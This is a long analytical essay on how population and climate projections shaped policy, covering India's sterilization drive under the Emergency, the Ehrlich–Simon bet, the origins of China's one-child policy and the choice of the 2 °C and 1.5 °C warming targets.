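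India's population grew nearly as large as Coale and Hoover's high projection. Income per person rose by about 50 percent, more than the 38 percent they had projected for that population but far less than the 95 percent they had projected for the smaller one. They had therefore somewhat overestimated how much the larger population would hold down income. Later research has not settled how large this effect is. Comparisons between countries found little link between population growth and growth in income per person, and in 1986 a National Research Council panel concluded that slower population growth would help most poor countries, but only moderately. In the 1990s, other economists found that having fewer children to support had helped East Asia's economies grow.

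Stephen Enke, an American economist, used similar reasoning to estimate the monetary value of preventing a birth. He estimated what a child would consume over a lifetime and subtracted what the child would produce as an adult, discounting both so that a rupee in the distant future counted for much less than a rupee now. He concluded that money spent on preventing births could raise income per person up to 100 times as much as money spent on production, and that governments could afford to pay people to be sterilized.

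The discount rate can turn this sum from a gain into a loss. Suppose a person consumes 100 a year for 60 years and produces 200 a year from age 15 to 60. Over a lifetime, the person produces 9,000 and consumes 6,000. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the birth is worth about 380 to everyone else. At 15 percent, it is a loss of about 500, because the person consumes from birth but produces nothing for the first 15 years. Enke used high rates of 10 percent or more.

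President Lyndon Johnson repeated a version of the result to the United Nations in June 1965, without giving a discount rate. He said that less than $5 spent on population control was worth $100 invested in economic growth.

### From forecast to quota

India's government had already adopted family planning as official policy in 1952, and the economists' work reached it through people its leaders knew. Frank Notestein, who founded the Princeton research office where Coale worked, helped India's health minister write her first population policy in 1955. Rebecca Jane Williams's *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014) cites a 1958 list of people and institutions in Asia who should receive Coale and Hoover's book.

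The 1961 census showed that India's population had grown by 21 percent in ten years. The historian Mytheli Sreenivas writes in *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India* that this was faster than demographers had predicted. The government raised its family planning budget more than fivefold and began to set targets for how many people in each state would accept contraception or sterilization.

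These targets counted sterilizations, although the forecast of population growth was a reason to want fewer births. An official could meet a quota with little effect on births by sterilizing an old man, or a couple who had already decided to stop having children. The quota also did not reflect the forecast's uncertainty.

When the monsoon failed in 1965, US President Lyndon Johnson released food aid to India in small installments while pressing its government to change its policies, mainly on farming but also on population. He told his aide Joseph Califano that he would not waste aid on countries that ignored their population problems. Indira Gandhi, India's new prime minister, visited him in 1966. Prakash concludes in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate* that the Americans used aid as leverage, though he notes that no record of the two leaders' conversations exists.

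That year India agreed to pay states 11 rupees for each intrauterine device, 30 for each vasectomy and 40 for each sterilization of a woman. States could divide the money among patients, staff and recruiters. The World Bank, the Ford Foundation and the Population Council had recommended such payments. The World Bank began lending India money for family planning in 1972.

Hunger made the payments hard to refuse. During the 1966–67 famine, 100,000 people in Bihar accepted sterilization or an intrauterine device, and 200,000 did so the following year. Most of the second group chose sterilization, which paid more. Prakash cites the historian Marika Vicziany, who argues that the program was therefore coercive long before 1975.

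In 1970 a Ford Foundation report warned Indian officials that another 130 million people in ten years would crush the economy, and it speculated about compulsory sterilization. India added about 135 million people between the 1971 and 1981 censuses, close to the forecast, but its economy still grew.

Critics of population control often cite National Security Study Memorandum 200, a secret American study completed in December 1974. It treated population growth in poor countries as a threat to political stability and to American mineral supplies, and listed India among 13 countries for special attention. The memorandum can explain little of what India did, because President Ford adopted its main recommendations in November 1975, five months after the Emergency began, and the United States had suspended development aid to India in 1971.

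### The Emergency

Gandhi declared a state of emergency on June 25, 1975. According to EBSCO, she faced a conviction for campaign fraud, an economic crisis and growing calls for her resignation. The government arrested tens of thousands of people, censored the press and canceled elections. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* recounts that her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilization the cornerstone of his own five-point program.

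In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced that India could not wait for education and economic development to reduce births. He raised the payments for sterilization, tied part of the states' federal funding to their results and let them make sterilization compulsory. Officials at every level then used whatever power they had, and train conductors and policemen had quotas to fill. People who refused could lose irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, rickshaw licenses, medical care and pay raises, among other things, according to the historian Matthew Connelly (quoted in Econlib, 2008).

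After the Emergency ended, a commission under J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, investigated it. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) reproduces the commission's figures of 2.6 million sterilizations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77. For several states, the table lists the number of sterilizations in 1976–77, the rate based on the 1971 census, and the seats that Gandhi's Congress party won in the March 1977 election.

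| State or territory | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilizations | Per 1,000 people | Congress seats, 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 34 | 0 of 7 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 24 | 1 of 40 |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 22 | 0 of 10 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 400,000 | 741,713 | 17 | 41 of 42 |
| Karnataka | 244,500 | 488,861 | 17 | 26 of 28 |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 10 | 11 of 20 |
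| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 | 9 | 0 of 85 |
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 15 | 154 of 542 |

Delhi performed nearly five times as many sterilizations as the central government had asked for. States competed to exceed their targets, and some set themselves higher ones.

The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization, or about one for every 6,000 operations over the two years. The true number of deaths caused by the operation may be higher or lower, since families did not report every death and the operation did not necessarily cause every death they reported. The commission also received 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people.

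Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. Anger over sterilization was one reason, but the table shows that the number of operations doesn't explain the result by itself. Uttar Pradesh had fewer operations per person than Andhra Pradesh or Karnataka, but Congress lost every seat in Uttar Pradesh and won nearly every seat in the other two states. Voters may have cared more about how officials had treated people. In Uttar Pradesh police fired on crowds protesting against sterilization, and in Haryana they surrounded the village of Uttawar and took men away for operations. The north also had stronger opposition parties, whose leaders Gandhi had jailed.

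The campaign also damaged voluntary family planning. *Impact of Changing National Population Policies on Sterilization* (1979), a study of hospital deliveries, found that the share of women with four living children who avoided sterilization fell from 77 percent in 1975 to 43 percent in 1976, then rose to 63 percent in 1977. Nationally, sterilizations dropped below one million in the year after the election. When the program recovered, it concentrated on women.

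The operations could not have prevented a famine in time, because sterilizing someone in 1976 did not reduce the number of people who needed food that year. Even if each of the 8.1 million operations had prevented two births by 1981, India would have had only about 16 million fewer people that year, a little over 2 percent of its population. Better wheat took much less time to have an effect, and farmers could go back to their old seed if the new kind did poorly.

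### What India would have done without the forecasts

Indian and British elites had blamed poverty on the number of poor people long before anyone projected the population of 2000. In 1888 the British viceroy attributed the threat of famine to overpopulation, though Origins finds no evidence that India's population was growing unusually fast. In 1940 a planning committee of the Congress party, chaired by Jawaharlal Nehru, warned that the "inferior social strata" were outbreeding the upper castes. The Bengal famine of 1943 persuaded many officials that India needed a population policy.

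These older ideas help explain why the program fell mainly on poor and lower-caste people, which a forecast of total population can't explain. Given them, India would probably have had a family planning program even without Ehrlich, the Paddocks or Coale and Hoover.

The argument for compulsion in India predates Ehrlich's book. In 1967 Sripati Chandrasekhar, the minister responsible for family planning, wanted to make sterilization compulsory for men with more than three children, but the cabinet refused. Ehrlich later argued that the United States should have pressed India to accept the idea. He also favored population control at home, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

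The economic forecasts probably had more influence than the famine forecasts. Williams argues that Gandhi's government saw sterilization as a technical remedy for poverty, and that it already regarded population control as a condition for economic development. Coale and Hoover had supported that belief with a numerical estimate. Nothing in their model favored force, but it made each sterilization look like a contribution to national income, and officials with quotas treated the operations that way.

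The suspension of democracy was the main reason the government went as far as it did. Ministers had discussed compulsion for years, and in 1972–73 doctors sterilized 3.1 million people at mass camps and clinics. But the cabinet had rejected compulsory sterilization while courts, newspapers and voters could still hold it to account, and the drive collapsed as soon as voters could end it. A more accurate forecast of wheat harvests would not have prevented the Emergency or removed Johnson's leverage in 1966, when India needed grain because of a real drought.

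Kerala offers a partial counterfactual. It missed its sterilization target in 1976–77, yet by about 1990 its women were having fewer than two children on average, without birth limits like China's. Its schools and health care were unusually good, especially for women, although it had also used payments and penalties earlier. Sreenivas describes village women in Uttar Pradesh who asked a visiting family planning worker for a girls' school, which would have been worth building whether or not the population forecasts were right.

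### Ehrlich's defense and the bet on metals

In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had worked with him on *The Population Bomb*, argued that the book's basic message was even more important than it had been forty years earlier. They said that the book had drawn attention to a real problem, that its stories of future disaster were scenarios, not predictions, and that new crops had delayed the crisis while badly damaging the environment. Paul Ehrlich also suggested that hunger and related diseases had killed 200 to 300 million people since 1968.

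The book labeled its stories as scenarios, but it stated its opening forecast of mass starvation without conditions. The later death toll covers four decades instead of one and includes diseases that kill malnourished people in ordinary years, so it is not evidence of the sudden, worldwide famine that the book forecast. The environmental argument is stronger, because intensive farming has drained aquifers and polluted rivers, but it concerns a different prediction.

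The economist Peter Klein (2009) replied in *Department of They Just Don't Get It* that the Ehrlichs had been wrong about resources, population growth and living standards. He is right about living standards but goes too far on population. Although growth slowed after the late 1960s, the world's population has more than doubled since the book appeared.

Klein's point about resources recalls a bet that Ehrlich made in 1980 with the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would make raw materials cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, and all five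 prices fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07, because the metals had lost 58 percent of their value.

The bet fairly tested whether population growth would soon make those metals scarce enough to raise their prices, but it did not test the famine forecasts. Price changes over a single decade also depend heavily on the starting date. Metals were expensive in 1980, and a cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. When the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900, Ehrlich's side won more than half of them.

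In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature, tropical forest area and the amount of rice and wheat grown per person. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, and compared the offer to betting on the condition of an athletics track instead of how fast the athletes would run.

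## Population projections and China's one-child policy

China's government began a campaign of forced birth control in 1980, three years after Indian voters ended a smaller and much shorter one. That September, the Communist Party asked its members to have only one child, and officials soon made the request a rule for most couples. The rule lasted until the end of 2015. In the months before the party's request, the missile scientist Song Jian had shown officials projections in which China's population passed four billion within a century. Scholars still disagree about whether his projections led to the policy or only supported a choice party leaders had already made.

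### *The Limits to Growth*

Song's work grew out of a Western debate about whether the world could support its growing population. The Club of Rome, a private group of businessmen, officials and scientists, sponsored a computer model of the world at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues described the model in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It linked population, food, industrial output, natural resources and pollution. In the model, more industry meant more food and medicine, which let the population grow, but it also used up resources and caused pollution.

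In the team's "standard run", which left these relationships unchanged, growth continued into the twenty-first century until resources became so costly to extract that industry collapsed. Population fell later, as food and medical care ran short. When the team doubled the stock of resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. The team presented the runs as tendencies rather than exact predictions.

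Much of the result comes from combining exponential growth with a fixed stock of resources. The team assumed that this stock would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 3 percent a year, it lasts about 72 years.

In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex objected that the MIT team had let consumption grow exponentially but had allowed technology only one-off improvements. When the group let technology improve by a percent or two every year, the collapse came later or did not happen. In the example above, if industry needs 2 percent less material each year for the same output, use grows by only about 1 percent a year and the stock lasts about 125 years. If industry needs 3 percent less each year, the stock lasts the full 250. Nobody can promise such improvement for a century, so the Sussex runs were not forecasts either. But they showed that the collapse depended on an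 assumption about technology, which the MIT team had chosen without much evidence.

### A beer in Twente

In the spring of 1975 a Chinese delegation arrived unannounced at the Twente University of Technology in the Netherlands. A young mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, showed Song around. Waning writes in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT* that the two ran out of conversation, so Olsder took Song for a beer and described a study inspired by the Club of Rome. The study was about what birth rates would correct an undesirable mix of ages on an imaginary island with no migration.

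Olsder's paper, quoted in Freakonomics' *The Academic Origins of China's One Child Policy*, describes how a population must be "steered" as quickly as possible to a chosen age profile. This is a problem in control theory, the mathematics of guiding a system to a target. Song had studied control theory in Moscow. He and Olsder met again at a conference in Helsinki in 1978.

Song had access to fast computers. He and his team calculated how China's population would change at different birth rates, and in late 1979 he began sending the results to officials. With three births per woman, the population would reach 4.26 billion in 2080, according to a report on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2024).

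The team also estimated that China's optimal population in about 2080 would be 700 million or less, although the country already had nearly a billion people. They argued that to reach that level, women would have to average closer to one child than two. Song's team had to choose this target itself, whereas an engineer guiding a missile is given one. The choice depended on how productive farms and factories would be by 2080, the same assumption that the Sussex group had questioned.

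### A century at three births

A rough calculation gives about the same total. In 1980 about 560 million people in China were under 27, which is close to the average age of women when they give birth. An average of 2.1 children per woman keeps each generation the same size, so with three children per woman, each generation is 3/2.1, or 1.43, times as large as the last. The table gives births in millions and assumes that everyone lives to 73, so the population in 2080 is everyone born after 2007.

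| Children per woman | Born 1980–2007 | Born 2007–2034 | Born 2034–2061 | Born 2061–2080 | Population in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 800 | 1,143 | 1,633 | 1,642 | 4.4 billion |
| 2.1 | 560 | 560 | 560 | 394 | 1.5 billion |
| 1.5 | 400 | 286 | 204 | 103 | 0.6 billion |

The arithmetic is sound, but the first row requires Chinese women to keep having three children each through a hundred years of economic change. By the 2070s they would be having about 86 million babies a year, nearly five times as many as in 1980. Fertility had also already fallen below three, from 5.81 children per woman in 1970 to 2.72 in 1978 (Gu and Cai 2011). Although it later rose briefly, it was never likely to stay at three for a century.

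As with the American energy projections for 2000, people soon repeated this projection without the condition it depended on. Yi Fuxian, a longtime critic of the policy, wrote in the Taipei Times (2023) that Song and the economist Tian Xueyuan "predicted" more than 4.2 billion people by 2080. Yi believes the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without any official limits.

### Who chose one child?

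The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that Song played the leading role. In *Just One Child* (2008), she describes how a handful of aerospace engineers took over population policy between 1978 and 1980. In UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), she explains that Mao Zedong had all but destroyed sociology and demography in China, while most defense scientists had been able to keep working. Song also had the backing of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser. Few demographers remained who could challenge Song's mathematics.

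Deng Xiaoping's new government wanted to be seen as scientific after Mao's purges. A review of *Just One Child* quotes Greenhalgh's claim that embracing science had become "politically essential to the regime's survival". Song offered computer projections and a frightening story that population growth was about to wreck the economy and the environment. Greenhalgh's earlier article, *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003), traced the policy's core ideas to Western science.

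The timing is the best evidence against Greenhalgh's account. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015), in *Challenging Myths About China’s One-Child Policy*, point out that party leaders were considering a one-child limit in 1978, about a year before Song began sending in his reports. Deng wanted income per person to grow as fast as possible, and Chen Muhua, the official in charge of birth planning, pushed for the limit. An archived encyclopedia article, *One-child policy*, says that Liang Zhongtang, who opposed the policy and attended the discussions in Chengdu, also rejects Greenhalgh's account. It quotes other scholars who wrote that the idea "came from leaders within the Party, not from scientists".

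The government had also been limiting births since the early 1970s, when it began a campaign with the slogan "later, longer, fewer". City women could not marry before 25, couples had to wait at least four years between births, and families could have at most two children in the city or three in the countryside. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles and pressed women with unauthorized pregnancies to have abortions. Whyte and colleagues show that the yearly number of sterilizations and abortions rose and fell with the enforcement drives, although other work has described the campaign as largely voluntary.

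Song's projections probably mattered most in the choice between one child and two. *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (White, 2016) credits the scientists with persuading Deng that a one-child limit was absolutely necessary, but he may already have wanted a strict limit. Without Song, China would probably still have tightened its rules, perhaps with more exceptions. Olsder thinks so too, though he has a personal interest in that conclusion because his own work influenced Song's.

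In 1979 Liang proposed a rival plan that would let every couple have two children if they married late and spaced the births widely. The government wanted no more than 1.2 billion people in 2000, and in 1985 John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that Liang's plan could meet that target. Officials could have asked for the same calculation in 1980, before committing to the one-child policy.

They could also have asked how much missing the target of 1.2 billion people would affect the government's economic goal, an income of $800 per person in 2000. If the economy produced $960 billion, 1.2 billion people would have $800 each, and 1.3 billion would have about $740. Economic growth could easily make up that difference. China had about 1.27 billion people in 2000 and still beat its income goal.

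### Enforcement

Under the new policy, couples needed a permit to have a child, and women had to have regular gynecological examinations. In cities, people who broke the rule could lose their jobs. In the countryside, parents depended on sons to work the land and support them in old age, and many resisted. Officials forced some women onto trucks and took them away for abortions or sterilization.

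In 1983, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilizations and 14.4 million abortions and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices. As in India, officials had to meet quotas for operations, so they had many women sterilized who had finished having children and were already using contraception. Some families killed or abandoned newborn daughters, and from the mid-1980s more of them aborted female fetuses. In 1984 the government relented and let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl.

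All this force did little at first to reduce births. Fertility dropped in 1980, rebounded, and fluctuated for most of the decade. The policy contributed to the rebound because officials focused on the number of children and neglected late marriage. A new marriage law also made it easier to marry young. The average age at first marriage fell by about two years, which accounts for at least 16 percent of the rise in fertility in 1981.

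Fertility fell below 2.1 births per woman around 1990 and has since fallen much further. Whyte and colleagues estimate that at least 70 percent of the decline since 1970 came before the one-child policy began.

### The 400 million births

In 2006 China's birth-planning commission announced that its program had prevented 400 million births. The number came from a study it had commissioned in the late 1990s. The researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. For that year, the extended line gave 28.4 births per 1,000 people, while the actual rate was 15.6. They added up the gaps for every year since 1970 and got 338 million births. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, so the one-child policy got credit for the fall in birth rates in the 1970s.

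Whyte and colleagues call the claim "entirely bogus". They compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits. By 1998 the average rate in those countries had fallen to 22 births per 1,000 people. In a population of 1.25 billion, the straight-line projection implies that China prevented 16 million births in 1998, while the comparison implies about 8 million. China's economy also grew faster than those of the 16 countries, so its birth rate would probably have fallen faster than theirs even without compulsory limits.

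Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, used the same 16 countries but reached a very different answer. He calculated that China would have had 520 million more people in 2015 if its fertility had followed theirs, and he attributed 400 million of the difference to the one-child program. His count included the children that the missing people would have had. Comparing China with Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy, he estimated that all of China's birth restrictions since 1970 had averted 360 million people.

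Researchers disagree mainly about what Chinese parents would have chosen after 1980. Whyte and colleagues note that China's East Asian neighbors reached very low fertility through economic growth and voluntary programs. Goodkind replies that other countries had higher fertility when they were as poor as China, and that most Chinese mothers would have had two children without the policy. His lowest estimate implies a population of about 1.74 billion in 2015, which is above the peak that Yi expects. Each of these totals depends on a hypothetical birth rate, so better data will not settle the argument.

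Goodkind's argument that the limits had a large effect is persuasive, because the comparison his critics chose implies one. But he does not claim the effect was worth having, and he leaves open how much of it a two-child limit would have achieved.

### Why reversal took 35 years

In 1980 officials assured doubters that China could change the policy if births fell too far, and in a letter to its members the party anticipated a change in thirty years. Neither assurance included a birth rate at which the limit would end. If the government had committed, for example, to ending the policy after five years in a row below 2.1 children per woman, it would have ended in about 1995.

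A trigger also works only if people trust the figures behind it, and enforcement had made the figures unreliable. From the early 1990s, a local official who missed the birth target could lose a promotion however well the economy did. Families who broke the rule typically owed two to seven years' income, so both officials and families had good reason to hide children. When survey data in 1995 put fertility at 1.4 children per woman, many Chinese demographers did not believe it.

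Some children were missing from the records, but researchers overestimated how many. A Peking University paper, *A Proposal to Allow Two Children Universally and Encourage Moderately Late Childbearing* (2012), found from the 2010 census that most earlier studies had overestimated fertility and therefore projected too much population growth and too little aging. This was assumption drag, and the policy had helped cause it by giving people a reason to underreport births.

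Local experiments provided evidence that didn't depend on a national projection. Areas with about 8.4 million people had let couples have two children if they had them late, and according to the 2012 paper, this had worked for more than twenty years. Formally comparing those areas with their neighbors every five years could have revealed the error well before 2015.

China's leaders had little wish to reexamine the policy. They tightened enforcement after crushing the 1989 protests, and again cited population growth when the 1990 census count exceeded the planned figure. In 2001, with fertility well below replacement, they wrote the existing limits into law. Zeng (2005) warned in *The Necessity and Feasibility of a Soft Landing to Two Children and Late Childbearing* that keeping the limits would worsen aging, pension shortfalls and the surplus of boys. The government waited another ten years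 to change the policy. Wang, Gu and Cai (2016) judge in *The End of China's One-Child Policy* that the change came at least a decade late, and partly blame academics who misinformed policy-makers.

In 2013 the government merged the birth-planning commission into a new health ministry and let couples have two children if either parent was an only child. About 11 million couples became eligible, but only 700,000 had applied by August 2014, according to ThinkAdvisor's *China's One-Child Policy* (2014). All couples could have two children from January 2016, and three from 2021.

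Births in China kept falling, from 9.54 million in 2024 to 7.92 million in 2025, according to *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* (Yi, 2026). When the one-child policy ended, the projection for 2025 was 14.33 million. Housing and schooling are expensive, and after 35 years of the policy many families regard one child as normal, so lifting the limit alone could not reverse the decline.

Chinese researchers now publish alarming projections of population decline rather than growth. *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations* (Zhang, 2025) projects that the population will fall from 1.41 billion to about 400 million after 2083 if birth and death rates stay at their 2023 levels. Zhang's calculation, like Song's, holds the birth rate constant for decades, but at roughly one child per woman instead of three.

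## Climate projections and the choice of 2 °C and 1.5 °C as targets

In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Climate scientists had been projecting warming for 45 years by then, and their projections have proved far more accurate than the forecasts of electricity demand and famine made in the same period. But projections can only estimate how much warming would follow from given emissions and what harm it might do, so choosing both targets also required a judgment about how much harm to accept.

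### Testing the physics apart from the emissions

A climate model calculates how temperature responds when the Earth's energy balance changes. Carbon dioxide, methane and some other gases trap heat that would otherwise escape to space, while some kinds of air pollution reflect sunlight. Scientists call the net change in the energy balance a forcing and measure it in watts per square meter. The modeler assumes future emissions of each gas, works out the forcing, and uses the model to calculate the warming.

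If people emit less than the modeler assumed, a projection will be too warm even when its physics is right, so a fair test has to separate errors in assumed emissions from errors in physics. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, collected 17 projections, 14 from papers published between 1970 and 1993 and the main one from each of the first three IPCC reports. They compared each with the warming observed between its publication and 2017, or an earlier date if the projection ended sooner. Ten were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

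The team then compared the warming per unit of forcing, using the formula

implied TCR = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF,

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing caused by people, and 3.7 watts per square meter is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. TCR stands for transient climate response, roughly the warming at the moment when carbon dioxide has doubled. Suppose a model projected 0.25 °C of warming per decade from forcing that grew by 0.5 watts, and the world actually warmed by 0.2 °C while forcing grew by 0.4. The projection was 25 percent too warm, but both ratios give a TCR of 1.85 °C, so the model's physics was right. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

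The best-known example is the projection NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 percent. In that scenario, forcing (the change in Earth's energy balance that drives warming) grew 27 percent faster than it actually did. Adjusting for this leaves an error of roughly 21 percent (1.54 divided by 1.27), which is within the uncertainty of the data. Hansen was nearly right about carbon dioxide but assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Governments had just agreed to phase out many halocarbons to protect the ozone layer, and this also prevented some of the warming he projected.

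Correcting for forcing made some models look worse. The table gives skill scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no warming.

| Projection | Score on temperature alone | Score after correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988 (middle scenario) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
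| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The earliest models left out the time it takes to heat the oceans, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too small. The two errors largely canceled out, which is why the correction raised the number of matches without raising the average score.

The test has limits. Three of the 17 projections are scenarios from a single model, Hansen's, a vague projection passes more easily than a precise one, and a match in global average temperature is weak evidence about rainfall or storms. Still, the early modelers projected warming when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so they couldn't have reached that result by extending a trend, as the electric utilities did. Hausfather's team wrote on the blog RealClimate (2019) that the current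 rate of warming is "pretty much what past climate models projected".

### How 2 °C became the limit

In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975), the Yale economist William Nordhaus needed a limit on carbon dioxide so that he could find the cheapest way to meet it. Estimates at the time put the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 0.6 to 2.4 °C. Nobody could estimate the damage that warming would do, so Nordhaus left damage out of his model and based the limit on the past climate. He suggested that 2 or 3 °C of further warming would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. He called his standards "arbitrary" and his method of setting them "simple and unsatisfactory".

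Hansen's testimony to Congress also left open how much warming would be dangerous. According to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*, a team at the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) took up that question for an international advisory group that preceded the IPCC. Its report, *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, edited by Rijsberman and Swart (1990), proposed two limits. Above 1 °C, ecosystems might respond in rapid and unpredictable ways, and above 2 °C the risk of grave damage would rise quickly. Models and ecological studies supported the general pattern, but the exact figures were expert opinion, agreed on by reviewers at a three-day workshop in Rotterdam. According to SEI's summary, the uncertainties were a reason to review the targets periodically. Diplomats later took up the 2 °C limit and ignored the lower one.

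In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change (WBGU) turned Nordhaus's idea into a calculation. It estimated the warmest global average of the last few hundred thousand years at 16.1 °C and added a tolerance of half a degree. The resulting limit of 16.6 °C was about 2 °C above the pre-industrial average. The 16.1 °C came from studies of past climate, but the half degree was the council's judgment. A tolerance of 0.3 °C would have given a limit of 1.8 °C, and a tolerance of 1 °C a limit of 2.5 °C. In *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, the political scientist Roger Pielke traces the figure in the Paris Agreement directly to this council. The title's word "arbitrary" is fair for the half degree but not for the rough size of the limit, since the council's reasoning could not have justified 4 °C.

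Comparison with past climates is also more useful for understanding how warming affects coral than how it affects people. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues (2016) point out that people can now protect themselves from the climate much better than their ancestors could, but the planet also has to support more than seven billion people.

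The European Union's environment ministers adopted the 2 °C limit in 1996. As Hare (2008), in *The EU, the IPCC and 2°C*, notes, they linked it to a limit on concentrations, which was 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Only the concentration limit depended on a climate model. If S is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the pre-industrial level was 280 parts per million, then 550 parts per million leads to warming of

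S × log₂(550/280) ≈ 0.97S.

The IPCC estimated that doubling the atmospheric concentration of CO2 would eventually cause between 1.5 and 4.5 °C of warming. The ministers' limit of 550 ppm therefore implied between 1.5 and 4.4 °C from CO2 alone. The limit was compatible with the 2 °C target only if the warming from a doubling was near the bottom of the IPCC's range. The EU later abandoned the 550 ppm limit and kept the 2 °C target, which its heads of government endorsed in 2005.

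In *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014) considers it an advantage of temperature targets that when scientists revise their estimate of climate sensitivity (S), governments have to change their emissions plans but not renegotiate the goal. A different projection would probably not have changed the 2 °C limit. If S had turned out to be half as large, the WBGU's calculation would have given the same answer, and countries could have emitted much more before reaching the limit.

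The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C. The Copenhagen conference only took note of the accord, and governments formally adopted the limit at Cancún in December 2010. The IPCC's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, and Knutti and his co-authors object that "no scientific assessment ever defended or recommended a particular target". They describe 2 °C as a political compromise between what governments thought tolerable and what they thought achievable.

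### The case for 1.5 °C

A global average does not show who would suffer from warming. If the world warmed by 2 °C on average, some places would warm by as much as 5 °C, and the sea would keep rising for centuries. Small island states had been asking for deep cuts in emissions since 1994, and they and the least developed countries argued for a limit of 1.5 °C. At Cancún they got governments to promise to review the 2 °C limit and consider lowering it.

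For that review, the UN brought scientists and negotiators together between 2013 and 2015 in a "structured expert dialogue". The dialogue's report rejected the idea of 2 °C as a guardrail below which warming is safe. It instead described the figure as "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended" and said that less warming would be better.

Newer projections of harm supported this conclusion. In 2007 the IPCC put the threshold for irreversible loss of the Greenland ice sheet at 1.9 °C or more, and in its next assessment it lowered the bottom of the range to 1 °C. Knutti and colleagues cite an estimate that very hot days become about six times as common with 1 °C of warming and more than 20 times as common with 2 °C. Harm rises steeply with warming, but they found little evidence of a single global threshold at 2 °C or any other temperature. The islands therefore had a good scientific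 argument for less warming, but not for choosing 1.5 °C over 1.4 or 1.6. By 2015 more than 100 countries supported 1.5 °C, and the Paris Agreement included it as a goal to pursue.

Governments included 1.5 °C in the Paris Agreement before researchers had studied that limit closely. Most of the low-emission scenarios then available exceeded 1.5 °C at least temporarily, according to Climate Analytics (2016), a research institute that supported the lower limit. In *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016) argued that the agreement reflected the latest science and was still achievable, though only with a transformation of modern society. Schellnhuber had been a member of the WBGU, a German government advisory council, when it proposed 2 °C.

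The Paris conference asked the IPCC to report on what limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require and what it would prevent. The IPCC's 2018 report compared the 1.5 °C and 2 °C limits.

| | 1.5 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Further decline of coral reefs | 70 to 90% | more than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | about one a century | at least one a decade |
| Sea level in 2100 | | about 10 cm higher than at 1.5 °C |
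| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions, 2010 to 2030 | about 45% | about 25% |
| Net zero carbon dioxide | around 2050 | around 2070 |

The last row is the source of "net zero by 2050". Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so it continues until they stop adding to that total. Any temperature limit therefore requires net zero emissions eventually, and a stricter limit requires them sooner. The date also depends on how much risk governments accept. The IPCC's scenarios either had about an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C or exceeded it only slightly and later returned below it, mostly by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

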